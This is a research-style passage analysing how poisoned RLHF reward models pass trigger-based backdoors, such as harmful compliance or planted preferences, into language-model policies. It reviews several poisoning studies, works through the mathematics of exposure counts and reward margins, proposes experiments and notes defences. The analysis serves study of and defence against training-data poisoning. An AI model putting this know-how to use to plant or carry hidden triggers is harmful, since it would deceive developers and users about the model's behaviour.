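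Baumgärtner and colleagues found that attacks using the 3B reward model succeeded only when its score on this test was at least 82.8%, apart from one success at 71.4%. The smaller model's 53.8% is well below either figure, but they reported no policy trained against it. Their result may also not carry over to PPO, because they used best-of-N training, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. That response is chosen whether it leads by 0.2 points or 2, so ranking matters more there than under PPO.

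### A small reward model that passed on its backdoor

An early experiment shows that a small reward model can pass on a backdoor. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, as the reward model for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 policy. The policy read film reviews from the IMDB dataset and classified each as positive or negative. Shi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the reward model's data with the trigger "cf", then used the trigger in prompts during reinforcement learning.

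The attack success rate was 97.23% in the reward model and 98.37% in the policy. The attack was thus about as effective in the policy as in the reward model, even though the policy had more than twenty times as many parameters. On reviews without the trigger, the policy's accuracy was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack.

However, the task was far easier than Rando and Tramèr's. The policy had to choose between two one-word answers, so it could easily find the one the attacker wanted. The poisoning rate was also twice Rando and Tramèr's threshold, and the attacker was a model provider who controlled the whole training process. Shi and colleagues describe these as initial experiments and give no results for lower poisoning rates or other reward models. Their result rules out a general minimum reward-model size for passing on a backdoor, but a small reward model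 could still make this harder when the planted behaviour is more complicated or less of the data is poisoned.

### Reward-model size without poison

Several studies have trained reward models of different sizes on clean data and measured the resulting policies. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's researchers trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7B policy with GRPO. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of fixed pairs, rose only from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest. The effect on the policy was clearer, with the 72B reward model giving the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, when scores were adjusted for length and style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test than the 7B reward model.

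The smaller reward models failed even though the policy responded to their scores. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes the smaller models' scores as noisier and says that training with them needed extra measures, such as a KL penalty, to stay stable.

A preference for long answers resembles a backdoor in that the developer does not want it, but the reward model rewards it and the policy learns it. This is evidence against the idea that small reward models have too little influence to pass on a flaw. The comparison is limited because every response has a length, so the policy can discover this flaw on any prompt, whereas a backdoor is rewarded only when the trigger and the planted behaviour occur together.

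Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, that larger reward models helped in creative writing. Their reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and acted as judges, picking the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. Among judges that gave a verdict directly, larger ones produced better 4B policies, as rated by a fixed 32B judge. This benefit continued as the judges grew larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned before answering.

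Accuracy was again a poor guide to policy quality. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, yet the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Poisoning might work differently with such judges, because a verdict shows which story the judge preferred but not by how much. If a poisoned judge picked verse every time, the policy would receive the same training signal whether the judge's preference was slight or strong.

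Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 work on scaling laws for overoptimisation gave later researchers a way to measure how policies exploit a reward model's mistakes. A strong "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train a weaker proxy. The policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model's scores show whether the policy's responses are really improving. Past a certain point, the proxy's score can keep rising while the gold score falls.

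*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this setup to summarising Reddit posts. Its 1B and 2.8B proxies began with similar accuracy, but the 1B proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses fell much faster during training. Size may not be the only cause, because the 2.8B proxy was also paired with a larger policy and a different gold judge. In another run, training a 6.9B policy with a 1B proxy raised the policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 46.4% to 87.3%. Although this is only one run, it shows that a reward model can have a large effect on a policy several times its size.

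A fall in the reward model's accuracy during training could also weaken a backdoor. As the policy's writing changes, a small poisoned reward model might stop detecting the behaviour the attacker wanted it to reward. Ono and colleagues measured ordinary summaries, so their results do not show whether a planted preference would fade faster or slower than a genuine one.

### Separating size from margin

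Rando and Tramèr, Shi and colleagues, and Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, because none of them varied only the size of a poisoned reward model and then measured the policy. Researchers could do this by training reward models of several sizes on the same data at a 3% poisoning rate, then running PPO with each from the same starting policy on the same prompts. They would also need to measure each reward model's margin on the policy's own triggered responses, since a larger model could differ in other ways.

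A test that takes less compute would keep the 7B reward model and change only its margin. Researchers could reverse Razin and colleagues' method of squeezing scores together, stretching the score differences on triggered prompts without changing any ranking. If the policy then learned the backdoor at 3%, a weak margin would be a likely cause of the original failure. If the policy still failed to learn it despite a large margin on its own responses, a bigger reward model would be unlikely to help just by strengthening the signal.

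## How often the trigger appears during training

A reward margin of any size can change the policy only when a rollout contains the trigger. At a low poisoning rate, few rollouts contain it, and the reward model rewards the opposite behaviour in the rest. PPO might therefore fail to learn the backdoor at a 3% poisoning rate because the policy trains on too few triggered prompts.

### Counting exposures

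Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for one pass over the 42,537 prompts from their preference data. If the policy wrote one response to each prompt, there were about 1,280 exposures to the trigger at a 3% poisoning rate and about 2,130 at 5%. Several responses per prompt would multiply both numbers.

If a share $p$ of the prompts contains the trigger, a batch of $B$ prompts has no triggered prompt with probability $(1-p)^B$.

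| Poisoning rate | Exposures in one pass | Batches of 16 with no trigger | Batches of 128 with no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 210 | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 430 | 85% | 28% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 61% | 2% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 52% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 44% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 19% | under 0.1% |

Rando and Tramèr built on a code library called Safe-RLHF. Published settings for that library draw one response per prompt and put 16 prompts on each GPU, so a run on eight GPUs would have batches of 128. If 3% of prompts contained the trigger, almost every update would include at least one of them.

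Batch size matters less than it may appear from the table. Averaged over a whole run, triggered prompts supply the same share of the training signal at any batch size. With smaller batches, a smaller fraction of updates include a triggered prompt, but the prompt has more influence on those updates. Smaller batches also allow more updates from the same prompts, about 2,660 with 16 per batch against 330 with 128, so the policy can move further at the same learning rate. *Is DPO Superior to PPO For LLM Alignment?* identifies a large batch size as a key factor in PPO's performance, but on ordinary tasks rather than rare triggers.

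Even a paper that lists its settings can leave the number of exposures unclear. Sanderson and colleagues used the same Anthropic harmlessness data and report an effective batch size of 16 and one pass through the data for PPO. That should take about 2,660 steps, yet they show results from as late as step 7,500. If each step used 16 new rollouts, a 5% rate would have given about 6,000 exposures by then, rather than the 2,130 expected from one pass. They may have counted smaller steps.

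### A threshold from a gradual increase

Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 5% produces a visible backdoor where there was none, though it adds only about 425 exposures, a quarter more than before. Such a small increase can have this effect because the policy learns from its own outputs, so learning speeds up as the planted behaviour becomes more common.

Suppose again that the attacker wants verse on prompts containing "heliotrope". Let $q$ be the probability of verse on such a prompt, $z$ its log-odds, $m$ the reward margin and $E$ the number of exposures so far. With plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ and no KL penalty, the average effect of one exposure is

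$$\frac{dz}{dE} = \eta\, m\, q(1-q)$$

When verse is rare, $q(1-q)$ is small and each exposure achieves little. Since $1/(q(1-q)) = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$, adding up the steps gives

$$2z + e^{z} - e^{-z} = C + \eta\, m\, E$$

where $C$ depends on the starting probability. Let verse start at 1%, and choose $\eta$ so that one pass at a 5% poisoning rate brings it to 50%. If the margin is the same at every rate, the other runs end as follows.

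| Poisoning rate | Probability of verse after one pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 4% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% |

The number of exposures alone can thus produce a sharp threshold, even when the reward margins are identical. Greedy decoding would make the threshold look even sharper. The starting probability and step size here are invented, so the table shows only that this explanation is possible.

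Rando and Tramèr's second pass at 3% offers a rough test. It brought the total to about 2,550 exposures, compared with 2,130 in a single pass at 5%. By the formula, verse would reach 94%, well above the 5% run. The real backdoor became visible after the second pass, which fits the idea that one pass had too few exposures, but it was weaker than the one at 5%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of triggered prompts.

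A smaller margin could explain the weaker result. The formula multiplies the margin by the number of exposures, so the 3% reward model's margin would have to be below about 83% of the 5% model's (2,127 divided by 2,552). That is plausible, because the score differences grew with the poisoning rate. But the second pass also doubled the number of ordinary rollouts, which the formula doesn't include.

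### Ordinary prompts train the same network

At a 5% poisoning rate, the policy earns reward for avoiding the planted behaviour on 95% of prompts, and training on these prompts changes many of the same weights as training on prompts with the trigger. A slightly larger model of the policy can illustrate the effect of this overlap. Let the log-odds of verse be $a$ on ordinary prompts and $a+b$ on prompts with "heliotrope", so that the weight $a$ is shared and $b$ responds only to the trigger.

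Suppose $b$ starts at zero. The reward model favours prose by $m$ points on ordinary prompts and verse by $m$ points on triggered ones. If a share $p$ of the prompts contains the trigger, the average gradients are proportional to

$$\text{for } a:\; -(1-2p)\,m \qquad\qquad \text{for } b:\; +p\,m$$

The log-odds of verse on triggered prompts change by the sum of the two, $-(1-3p)\,m$. This is negative when fewer than a third of the prompts contain the trigger, so training at first makes verse less likely even on the prompts where the reward model favours it. This effect fades once the policy has stopped writing verse on ordinary prompts, but by then it may rarely write verse on triggered ones either.

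A real network can respond to a trigger through many weights at once and far more strongly than this, so one third is not a prediction of the poisoning rate an attacker needs. The optimiser matters too. Adam, a common one, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, which can enlarge the updates to weights that only the trigger activates.

Sanderson and colleagues' results show that the spillover from ordinary prompts can be large. Their poisoned SFT data had produced models that complied with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. They then ran PPO with a clean reward model and clean prompts, and compliance fell to near zero in all four models they tested. No PPO prompt contained the trigger phrase, so training on ordinary prompts must have suppressed the triggered behaviour. The KL penalty discouraged the policy from drifting from its backdoored starting point, but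 only on the rollouts it produced, none of which contained the trigger.

The same effect may help explain why Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack worked at 3%, since fewer ordinary conversations about murder were left to train the policy to refuse. Training also included a supervised loss on a separate dataset to preserve the model's other abilities. That dataset presumably had no triggers, so it would have diluted the signal slightly more.

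### One batch worked by hand

A rare rollout's influence also depends on how the trainer turns scores into advantages. The simplest method, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* shows in code, subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward. Many PPO implementations then divide the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch.

Suppose one prompt in a batch of 16 contains "heliotrope" and the policy happens to answer it in verse. The other 15 prompts are ordinary and get prose answers of varying quality. The poisoned reward model gives the verse a 3, but would give an average prose answer to the same prompt a 1. The mean reward for the batch is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.93.

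| Rollouts | Score | Minus the batch average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weak prose answers | 0 | −1.125 | −1.21 |
| 5 average prose answers | 1 | −0.125 | −0.13 |
| 5 good prose answers | 2 | +0.875 | +0.94 |
| 1 verse answer to "heliotrope" | 3 | +1.875 | +2.02 |

The verse is one of 16 rollouts, or about 6% of the batch, but it accounts for 15% of the total absolute advantage. Here normalisation slightly increases the verse's advantage, from 1.875 to 2.02.

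If the ordinary answers score −4, 1 and 6 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the batch average stays at 1.125 and the verse's lead over it is unchanged, but the standard deviation rises to 3.98. After normalisation, the verse's advantage is only 0.47. The reward margin is still 2 points, but the push towards verse is less than a quarter as strong because scores vary more on prompts unrelated to the trigger.

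A batch average can also hide the margin altogether. The preference data determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so the poisoned reward model might score everything on "heliotrope" prompts 2 points lower. Verse would then get a 1 and average prose a −1. In a batch with the original 15 ordinary answers, the verse would match the batch average of 1 and have an advantage of zero. A prose answer in its place would have an advantage of −1.875, so the update would discourage that answer without specifically encouraging verse.

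Over many rollouts these offsets cancel, because discouraging all the prose answers has the same average effect as encouraging verse, but they may not cancel over only a few exposures. If the policy writes verse on 1% of triggered prompts, 1,280 exposures produce about 13 verse answers, so a few unlucky batches could affect the outcome.

Comparing several responses to the same prompt, as RLHF Book does in its RLOO example, removes the offset. PPO's value function can also remove it, because it predicts the reward from the prompt. But the value function must first learn that "heliotrope" lowers the scores, and it can learn this only from the triggered rollouts.

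### What else changes with the poisoning rate

When the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 10%, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell only slightly, from 30.4% to 27.2%. But the number of exposures to the trigger rose two and a half times, and the policy went from no visible backdoor to a strong one. This suggests that exposure was the limiting factor.

The margins also grew, as did the number of flipped examples that Rando and Tramèr left in the SFT data. The 4% and 5% settings therefore differ in the reward model, the PPO prompts and the starting policy at once.

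The 3% attack that flipped the pairs with the largest score differences comes closest to separating the effect of trigger frequency from that of the reward model, because it strengthened the reversal in the reward model without adding triggered prompts. If it did not make the policy easier to poison, as Pathmanathan and colleagues read the results, low exposure to the trigger becomes a more likely cause. This is weak evidence, though, because Rando and Tramèr measured the reversal only on Anthropic's pairs.

 

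### A crossed experiment

Researchers could separate these causes by varying the two rates independently. For example, they could train reward models on data poisoned at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, then run PPO four times with each model, putting the trigger in 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the prompts. The standard design covers only the four of these 16 combinations in which the two rates match.

Every run should start from the same policy, with clean SFT data, and use the same number of prompts and updates. The trigger should go on randomly chosen prompts already in the PPO set, since adding new harmful prompts would change more than the trigger's frequency. Repeated runs and sampled test responses would show whether any apparent threshold is real.

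If the 3% reward model passes on its backdoor when 10% of the prompts contain the trigger, its margin was large enough and the trigger was too rare in the original run. If the 5% reward model still passes on its backdoor when only 3% of the prompts contain the trigger, the original failure at 3% was more likely due to the weaker reward model. Margin and trigger frequency could both matter. In the simple formula above, a reward model with 80% of the margin needs 25% more exposures, so putting the trigger in about 6% of the prompts would compensate for the 3% model's smaller margin.

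A run with a clean reward model and the trigger in 10% of the prompts would serve as a control. Rando and Tramèr released their code and their most important models, including poisoned reward models, so much of the preparation is already done.

Sanderson and colleagues varied the poisoning of the SFT data and the preference data separately, but they reused the poisoned preference data for PPO. The corruption of the reward model and the frequency of the trigger therefore still rose together, so the experiments don't separate their effects.

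### When the developer uses other prompts

All these counts assume that the PPO stage reuses the attacker's prompts. If only a fraction $f$ of the PPO prompts comes from the preference data, the trigger appears in a fraction $fp$ of the PPO prompts. When $f$ is one half, the policy trains on the trigger as often at a 5% poisoning rate as it would at a 2.5% rate with full reuse.

Without prompt reuse, the trigger appears only as often as other people happen to type it. Suppose "heliotrope" occurs in one prompt in 100,000. A PPO set of 31,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's, would contain it 0.3 times on average, and about three in four such sets would not contain it at all. For an invented string such as "SUDO" followed by random digits, the expected number is practically zero.

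An attacker can make the trigger appear more often during training by choosing a common word. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used questions beginning with "How", which already occurred in its PPO prompts. A word found in 20% of prompts would appear in 97% of batches of 16 without anyone planting it. However, ordinary users would also set off the backdoor constantly, making it easier to notice and useless as a secret password. An attack with no trigger, like the one Baumgärtner and colleagues used to promote a chosen target, does not depend on a particular word appearing.

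Because the attack depends on the trigger appearing in PPO prompts, a developer can defend against it by drawing those prompts from a source that the preference annotators cannot write to. This would block a rare trigger at any poisoning rate, provided the attacker cannot add prompts to that source. With InstructGPT, an attacker with an API account might have been able to submit triggered prompts there too.

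## Whether the starting model ever produces the rewarded behaviour

A triggered prompt helps the attacker only if the policy answers it in the way the poisoned reward model favours. In most backdoor experiments, the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. The policy may therefore almost never comply when reinforcement learning starts, and the backdoor could fail for that reason alone.

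### How the base rate sets the pace

Suppose the policy has only two possible responses to a "heliotrope" prompt, verse with probability $p$ and prose with probability $1-p$. A language model sets its probabilities through a softmax function, which for two options reduces to $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of verse. If prose scores $r_0$ and verse scores $m$ points more, the expected reward is

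$$J = r_0 + p\,m$$

The slope of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, so the expected policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,m$$

The previous section's rule for the effect of one exposure is this gradient multiplied by the step size.

Splitting the gradient by rollout shows where the push comes from. If the value function correctly predicts the average reward, a verse rollout has an advantage of $(1-p)m$ and a prose rollout has an advantage of $-pm$. The slopes of their log-probabilities are $1-p$ and $-p$. Weighting each product by how often the rollout occurs gives

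$$p\,(1-p)^2\,m \;+\; (1-p)\,p^2\,m \;=\; p(1-p)\,m$$

Verse rollouts contribute a fraction $1-p$ of the expected update to the policy. When the base rate $p$ is 1%, that fraction is 99%, and a single verse rollout moves the policy nearly ten thousand times as far as a single prose rollout.

The table applies this to 1,280 exposures, the number that one pass would give at a 3% poisoning rate with one rollout per prompt. It holds the base rate fixed.

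| Base rate | Expected push per exposure, as a share of the margin | Expected verse rollouts | Chance of no verse at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 13 | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 64 | practically zero |

In a real run, each verse rollout makes the next one more likely. With that feedback included in the equation, a policy that starts at 0.1% needs about 41 times as many exposures to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. Supervised training on verse examples is far less sensitive to the starting point, because the data contains verse whether or not the policy would write it. Its gradient is $1-p$, so starting at 0.1% instead of 5% only doubles the number of steps.

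The KL penalty changes the gradient to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[m - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds at the start. The penalty is zero at first, so it does not slow the early steps. Training stops when $z = z_{\text{ref}} + m/\beta$, in agreement with the exact solution given earlier. A low base rate thus slows training and also lowers the endpoint. With $\beta = 0.3$, bringing verse to 50% at the optimum takes a margin of about 2.1 points from a base rate of 0.1%, but only 0.9 points from 5%.

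Real policies can give more than two responses, which can make the attacker's task easier. A reward model that favours verse may also give some credit to prose with an occasional rhyme. The policy could then move towards verse through intermediate responses, each common enough to appear in the rollouts. A policy that never fully complies with a harmful request may sometimes give a hesitant or partial answer, which could serve as a similar intermediate step. The two-response calculation is most accurate when the reward model scores everything short of the full behaviour about the same.

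### More rollouts do not remove the problem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result, two years before the work on reward variance described earlier. For any prompt $x$, the size of the expected gradient is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma(x)\; s(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. In the two-response case, $s = m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The bound is loose for rare behaviour, because cutting a small $p$ by a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10, while the two-response gradient falls by a factor of nearly 1,000.

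The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each iteration, when the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts. The Adam optimiser does not remove this limit, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and each prompt's share stays small. A possible exception is weights that only the trigger activates.

A low base rate can hinder learning in two ways. The policy may by bad luck never sample the rewarded response, or it may sample it at the expected rate and still learn slowly because that rate is so low. Razin and colleagues ruled out the first by using classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on examples where the starting model almost never gave the correct answer, while supervised training reached it quickly.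 Drawing more rollouts per update would therefore make the gradient estimates in a poisoned run less noisy, but it would not increase the expected gradient.

On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Common remedies, including higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, all did worse. A round of SFT beforehand raised the reward to 0.537, and most of that gain remained with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps.

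An attacker who can add a few examples to the SFT data might do the same for a planted preference. The parallel is not exact, because these experiments used small models and no reward models trained on human preferences.

### Best-of-32 training and its two thresholds

Baumgärtner and colleagues tracked the planted behaviour from the end of SFT through each round of training. Their attack promoted mentions of a target without any trigger, so the behaviour could appear in any rollout.

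Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), two sentiments and two datasets, which makes 24 attacks. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned replies. The added preference pairs amounted to 1% of the Reddit preference data and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also put poisoned replies into the SFT data, where these made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples, respectively. The base rates they measured therefore include the effect of poisoning the SFT data.

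The policy was an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. In each of three rounds, it generated 32 responses per prompt, a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best, and the policy was trained on the selected responses. An attack counted as successful if the share of desired responses rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded.

Drawing 32 responses makes rare behaviour much easier to find. If each response shows it with probability $p$, at least one of the 32 does so with probability

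$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

At $p = 0.8\%$ this is 23%, compared with 0.8% for a single response. If the reward model always selected the planted behaviour and the policy learned to reproduce the selected responses perfectly, one round would raise the behaviour's rate from 0.8% to 23%, and a second would raise it close to 100%. PPO with one rollout per prompt does not produce a comparable jump.

The actual runs varied widely. The accuracy column uses the same test as before, the attacker's message against the response people had originally preferred.

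| Target and dataset | Reward-model accuracy | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa, positive, Anthropic | 94.0% | 9.2% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Coca-Cola, negative, Anthropic | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Pfizer, positive, Reddit | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Coca-Cola, positive, Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Refugees, positive, Anthropic | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |

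The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the base rate, because the reward model for the Coca-Cola attack was also much weaker. The two Reddit attacks are a better comparison, since their reward models were almost equally accurate. The target that started at 29.8% came to dominate the outputs, while the one that started at 3.2% barely changed. Yet the refugees attack started at 3.1%, with a similarly accurate reward model, and reached 99.7%. Something besides the base rate and the reward model's accuracy must have mattered, possibly the dataset, which was different for the refugees attack.

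Baumgärtner and colleagues draw two approximate thresholds from the 24 attacks. The first is the reward-model accuracy of 82.8% described earlier, and only the negative Coca-Cola attack succeeded below it. The second is a starting rate of 5.3%, where the starting rate is how often the desired reply appeared after SFT. In their full results, all 12 attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, but so did six of the other 12, so a high starting rate was enough in these runs but not necessary. An accurate reward model was not enough, since three of the six failed attacks had reward models above 82.8%.

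They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean policy already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. This goes further than the evidence supports, given the six successes from lower starting points. They also never trained a policy with clean SFT data and a poisoned reward model.

The 5.3% figure probably does not measure individual samples either. Baumgärtner and colleagues say it does, but it matches a column of results that they elsewhere describe as the share of prompts whose top-ranked reply contained the target. Poisoned replies made up 5.1% of the Reddit SFT data, so a policy that imitated the data should have mentioned the target in roughly 5% of its responses. But the reported figure for positive mentions of Shell after SFT is 31.1%, which is easier to explain if a poisoned reward model had already picked the best of 32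 replies.

If the reward model always ranked the planted behaviour first, the behaviour would have to appear in only 0.17% of individual samples to make up 5.3% of the top-ranked ones. That rate would be higher if the reward model were less reliable. In either case, 5.3% is not a base rate that PPO would need.

The stalled Coca-Cola attack on the Reddit data suggests that an average rate can also hide differences between prompts. If each response had a 3.2% chance of praising Coca-Cola, about 65% of prompts would have had at least one such response among the 32, yet the share of such responses rose only to 3.8%. One explanation is that the reward model did not score the policy's own mentions of Coca-Cola above its other responses, despite being accurate on PaLM's replies. Another is that the mentions clustered on a few prompts, such as questions about food and drink, and the base rate was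 near zero everywhere else. The average would then be a poor guide to most prompts, and the same could happen under PPO.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested the SFT poison without the poisoned reward model. They used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policies' responses, and it selected few that mentioned the target until most of the responses mentioned it. They did not train on the selections, so the test simulates a clean reward model's first selection at each stage, not a full run. It suggests that raising the base rate achieves little when the reward model does not favour the behaviour.

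### Poisoning the SFT data and the reward model together

Sanderson and colleagues tested this combination with PPO, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as policies. They poisoned the SFT data, the preference data or both with the same trigger phrase. They measured how many held-out harmful requests each policy complied with when the phrase was present, using 250 test prompts for most comparisons.

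When the SFT data was clean, poisoning 5% of the preference data and reusing that data for PPO produced almost no compliance. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the SFT data also left almost no compliance after PPO with a clean reward model. When both datasets were poisoned, the attack succeeded in the three larger policies but not in the 1.7B one.

Poisoning the reward model alone may have failed simply because the starting policy rarely complied, leaving few compliant responses to reward. The SFT data included 4,500 examples of refusals, so a policy trained on the clean version had learned to refuse requests much like those in the test. Sanderson and colleagues report near-zero compliance for SFT models on prompts without the trigger. However, even zero compliant responses out of 250 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Over the roughly 2,130 exposures of a single pass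 at 5%, a base rate of 0.1% gives about two compliant rollouts, while 1.2% gives about 26.

In the successful combination, the SFT poison had already made compliance with triggered requests common, so the policy did not have to discover the behaviour. Training on ordinary prompts would have suppressed it, as it did in the runs with a clean reward model, but the poisoned reward model rewarded it on triggered prompts. The result shows that PPO can preserve a common behaviour that the reward model favours, but not how far PPO can amplify one that starts at a rate of 1% or 5%.

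Smaller amounts of SFT poison also worked. In Llama 3, with 5% of the preference data poisoned, altering 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples out of 24,500 in total) was enough to open a clear gap between clean reward scores with and without the trigger. This resembles Razin and colleagues' finding that a little supervised training can make a reward learnable, but we would need the compliance rate just before PPO to tell whether PPO amplified the behaviour or only preserved it.

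The paper is inconsistent about which model produced part of this evidence. Its heatmaps show the attack succeeding under PPO only when the SFT data and the reward model are both poisoned. The caption attributes these results to Qwen 1.7B, but the text describes that model as "entirely resistant" to the combined attack. Separate score distributions for Llama 3 show the same pattern across the poisoning rates, so the main finding does not depend on the heatmaps. However, it is unclear which policy had the near-zero success rate when only the reward model was poisoned.

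In another experiment, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1% of Llama 3's SFT refusals with one trigger phrase and 3% of the preference data with another. After PPO, the SFT phrase had no measurable effect on clean reward scores and the preference-data phrase had almost none. This fits the idea that the policy must already show the behaviour in response to the same trigger that the reward model recognises. However, the poisoning rates were also lower than in the main experiment, which may partly explain the weaker result.

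They also inserted a round of DPO between SFT and PPO, and poisoned the reward model at 5% in every case.

| SFT data | DPO data | Effect of the trigger after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Largely suppressed |
| Clean | Poisoned | Clear drop in clean reward scores |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Strong |

The results were similar for Llama 3 and Qwen3 8B. In the first row, clean DPO had already suppressed the SFT backdoor before PPO began, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. We would expect this if the starting model rarely produced the backdoored behaviour. It also suggests that an extra stage of clean preference training could serve as a defence, because it can remove the behaviour that the poisoned reward model would reinforce.

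In the second row, the poisoned reward model's contribution is uncertain because poisoned DPO can install a backdoor by itself, and there is no matching run in which clean PPO followed poisoned DPO.

### The conflict with Rando and Tramèr

Rando and Tramèr obtained a backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate, the same rate at which poisoning only the reward model failed for Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned their SFT data, so their main experiments resemble Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack. The two results would agree if the base rate of the rewarded behaviour came from the poisoned SFT data in both cases.

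But their footnote about the attack also working with clean SFT data gives no success rate, poisoning rate or model size. It is evidence that the attack does not strictly need poisoned SFT data, but it does not show that the threshold would stay at 5% with clean data. The attack might have been weaker, or needed 10% poisoning.

In the supervised baseline, SFT alone produced no backdoor on unseen prompts, which suggests that the SFT poison did not raise the base rate in general. This does not settle whether the footnote is right, because PPO reused the conversations from the SFT data, where the policy had already seen each triggered prompt paired with the more harmful response. The policy could have partly memorised those responses and produced them in its rollouts, while refusing the unfamiliar test prompts. PPO might then have spread the behaviour to new prompts. The relevant base rate is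 therefore the one on triggered training prompts, measured just before PPO.

Even with clean SFT data, Rando and Tramèr's policies may have started out giving harmful responses more often than Sanderson and colleagues' did. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and describe no separate set of refusals. Clean PPO then raised the policies' harmlessness scores substantially, which suggests that the SFT policies still gave a fair number of poor or harmful responses. A poisoned reward model could have reinforced these on triggered prompts. Of the possible explanations, this one accounts most directly for both the footnote and the later experiments, in which poisoning the reward model alone failed.

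The test prompts also differed. Rando and Tramèr tested on held-out conversations from the Anthropic dataset they used for PPO. Sanderson and colleagues ran PPO on Anthropic's conversations but tested on direct harmful requests from the dataset that supplied their SFT refusals. A policy could have learned to comply on triggered Anthropic conversations but not on direct requests. Poisoned SFT data would have removed the need to generalise, because it linked the trigger to compliance on prompts of the tested kind. Testing the policies trained with clean SFT data on triggered Anthropic prompts would show whether the reward-model attack failed or worked but did not generalise.

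A small difference in the poisoning threshold could explain why an attack at a 5% poisoning rate succeeded in one setup and failed in another. With a single pass of PPO, 5% is the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr saw a universal backdoor, so a modest difference in models or settings could have moved the threshold to 6% or 7%. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and trained only a small set of added weights during PPO (LoRA), with a raised learning rate to compensate.

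The choice of measure is less likely to explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr compared clean reward scores. Sanderson and colleagues counted compliant answers, but they also plotted clean reward scores for Llama 3, and those scores separated only when both stages contained poison.

One test would start from a policy trained on clean SFT data and sample perhaps 1,000 responses to triggered training prompts before PPO, to measure how often the rewarded behaviour already appears. Researchers could then raise this base rate without teaching the trigger by adding SFT examples that show the behaviour on a small random share of ordinary prompts. If PPO with the same poisoned reward model failed to instil the behaviour from a base rate of 0.1% but succeeded from 5%, the reward model's signal was strong enough in both cases.

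### Policy size

Sanderson and colleagues describe a capacity threshold because the 1.7B policy showed almost no effect even with 10% of the preference data and 2% of the SFT refusals poisoned. This might suggest that larger policies are easier to poison, but Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% poisoning threshold in 7B and 13B policies. Both results could hold if size affects vulnerability only below some point between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but one small model is weak evidence for such a point.

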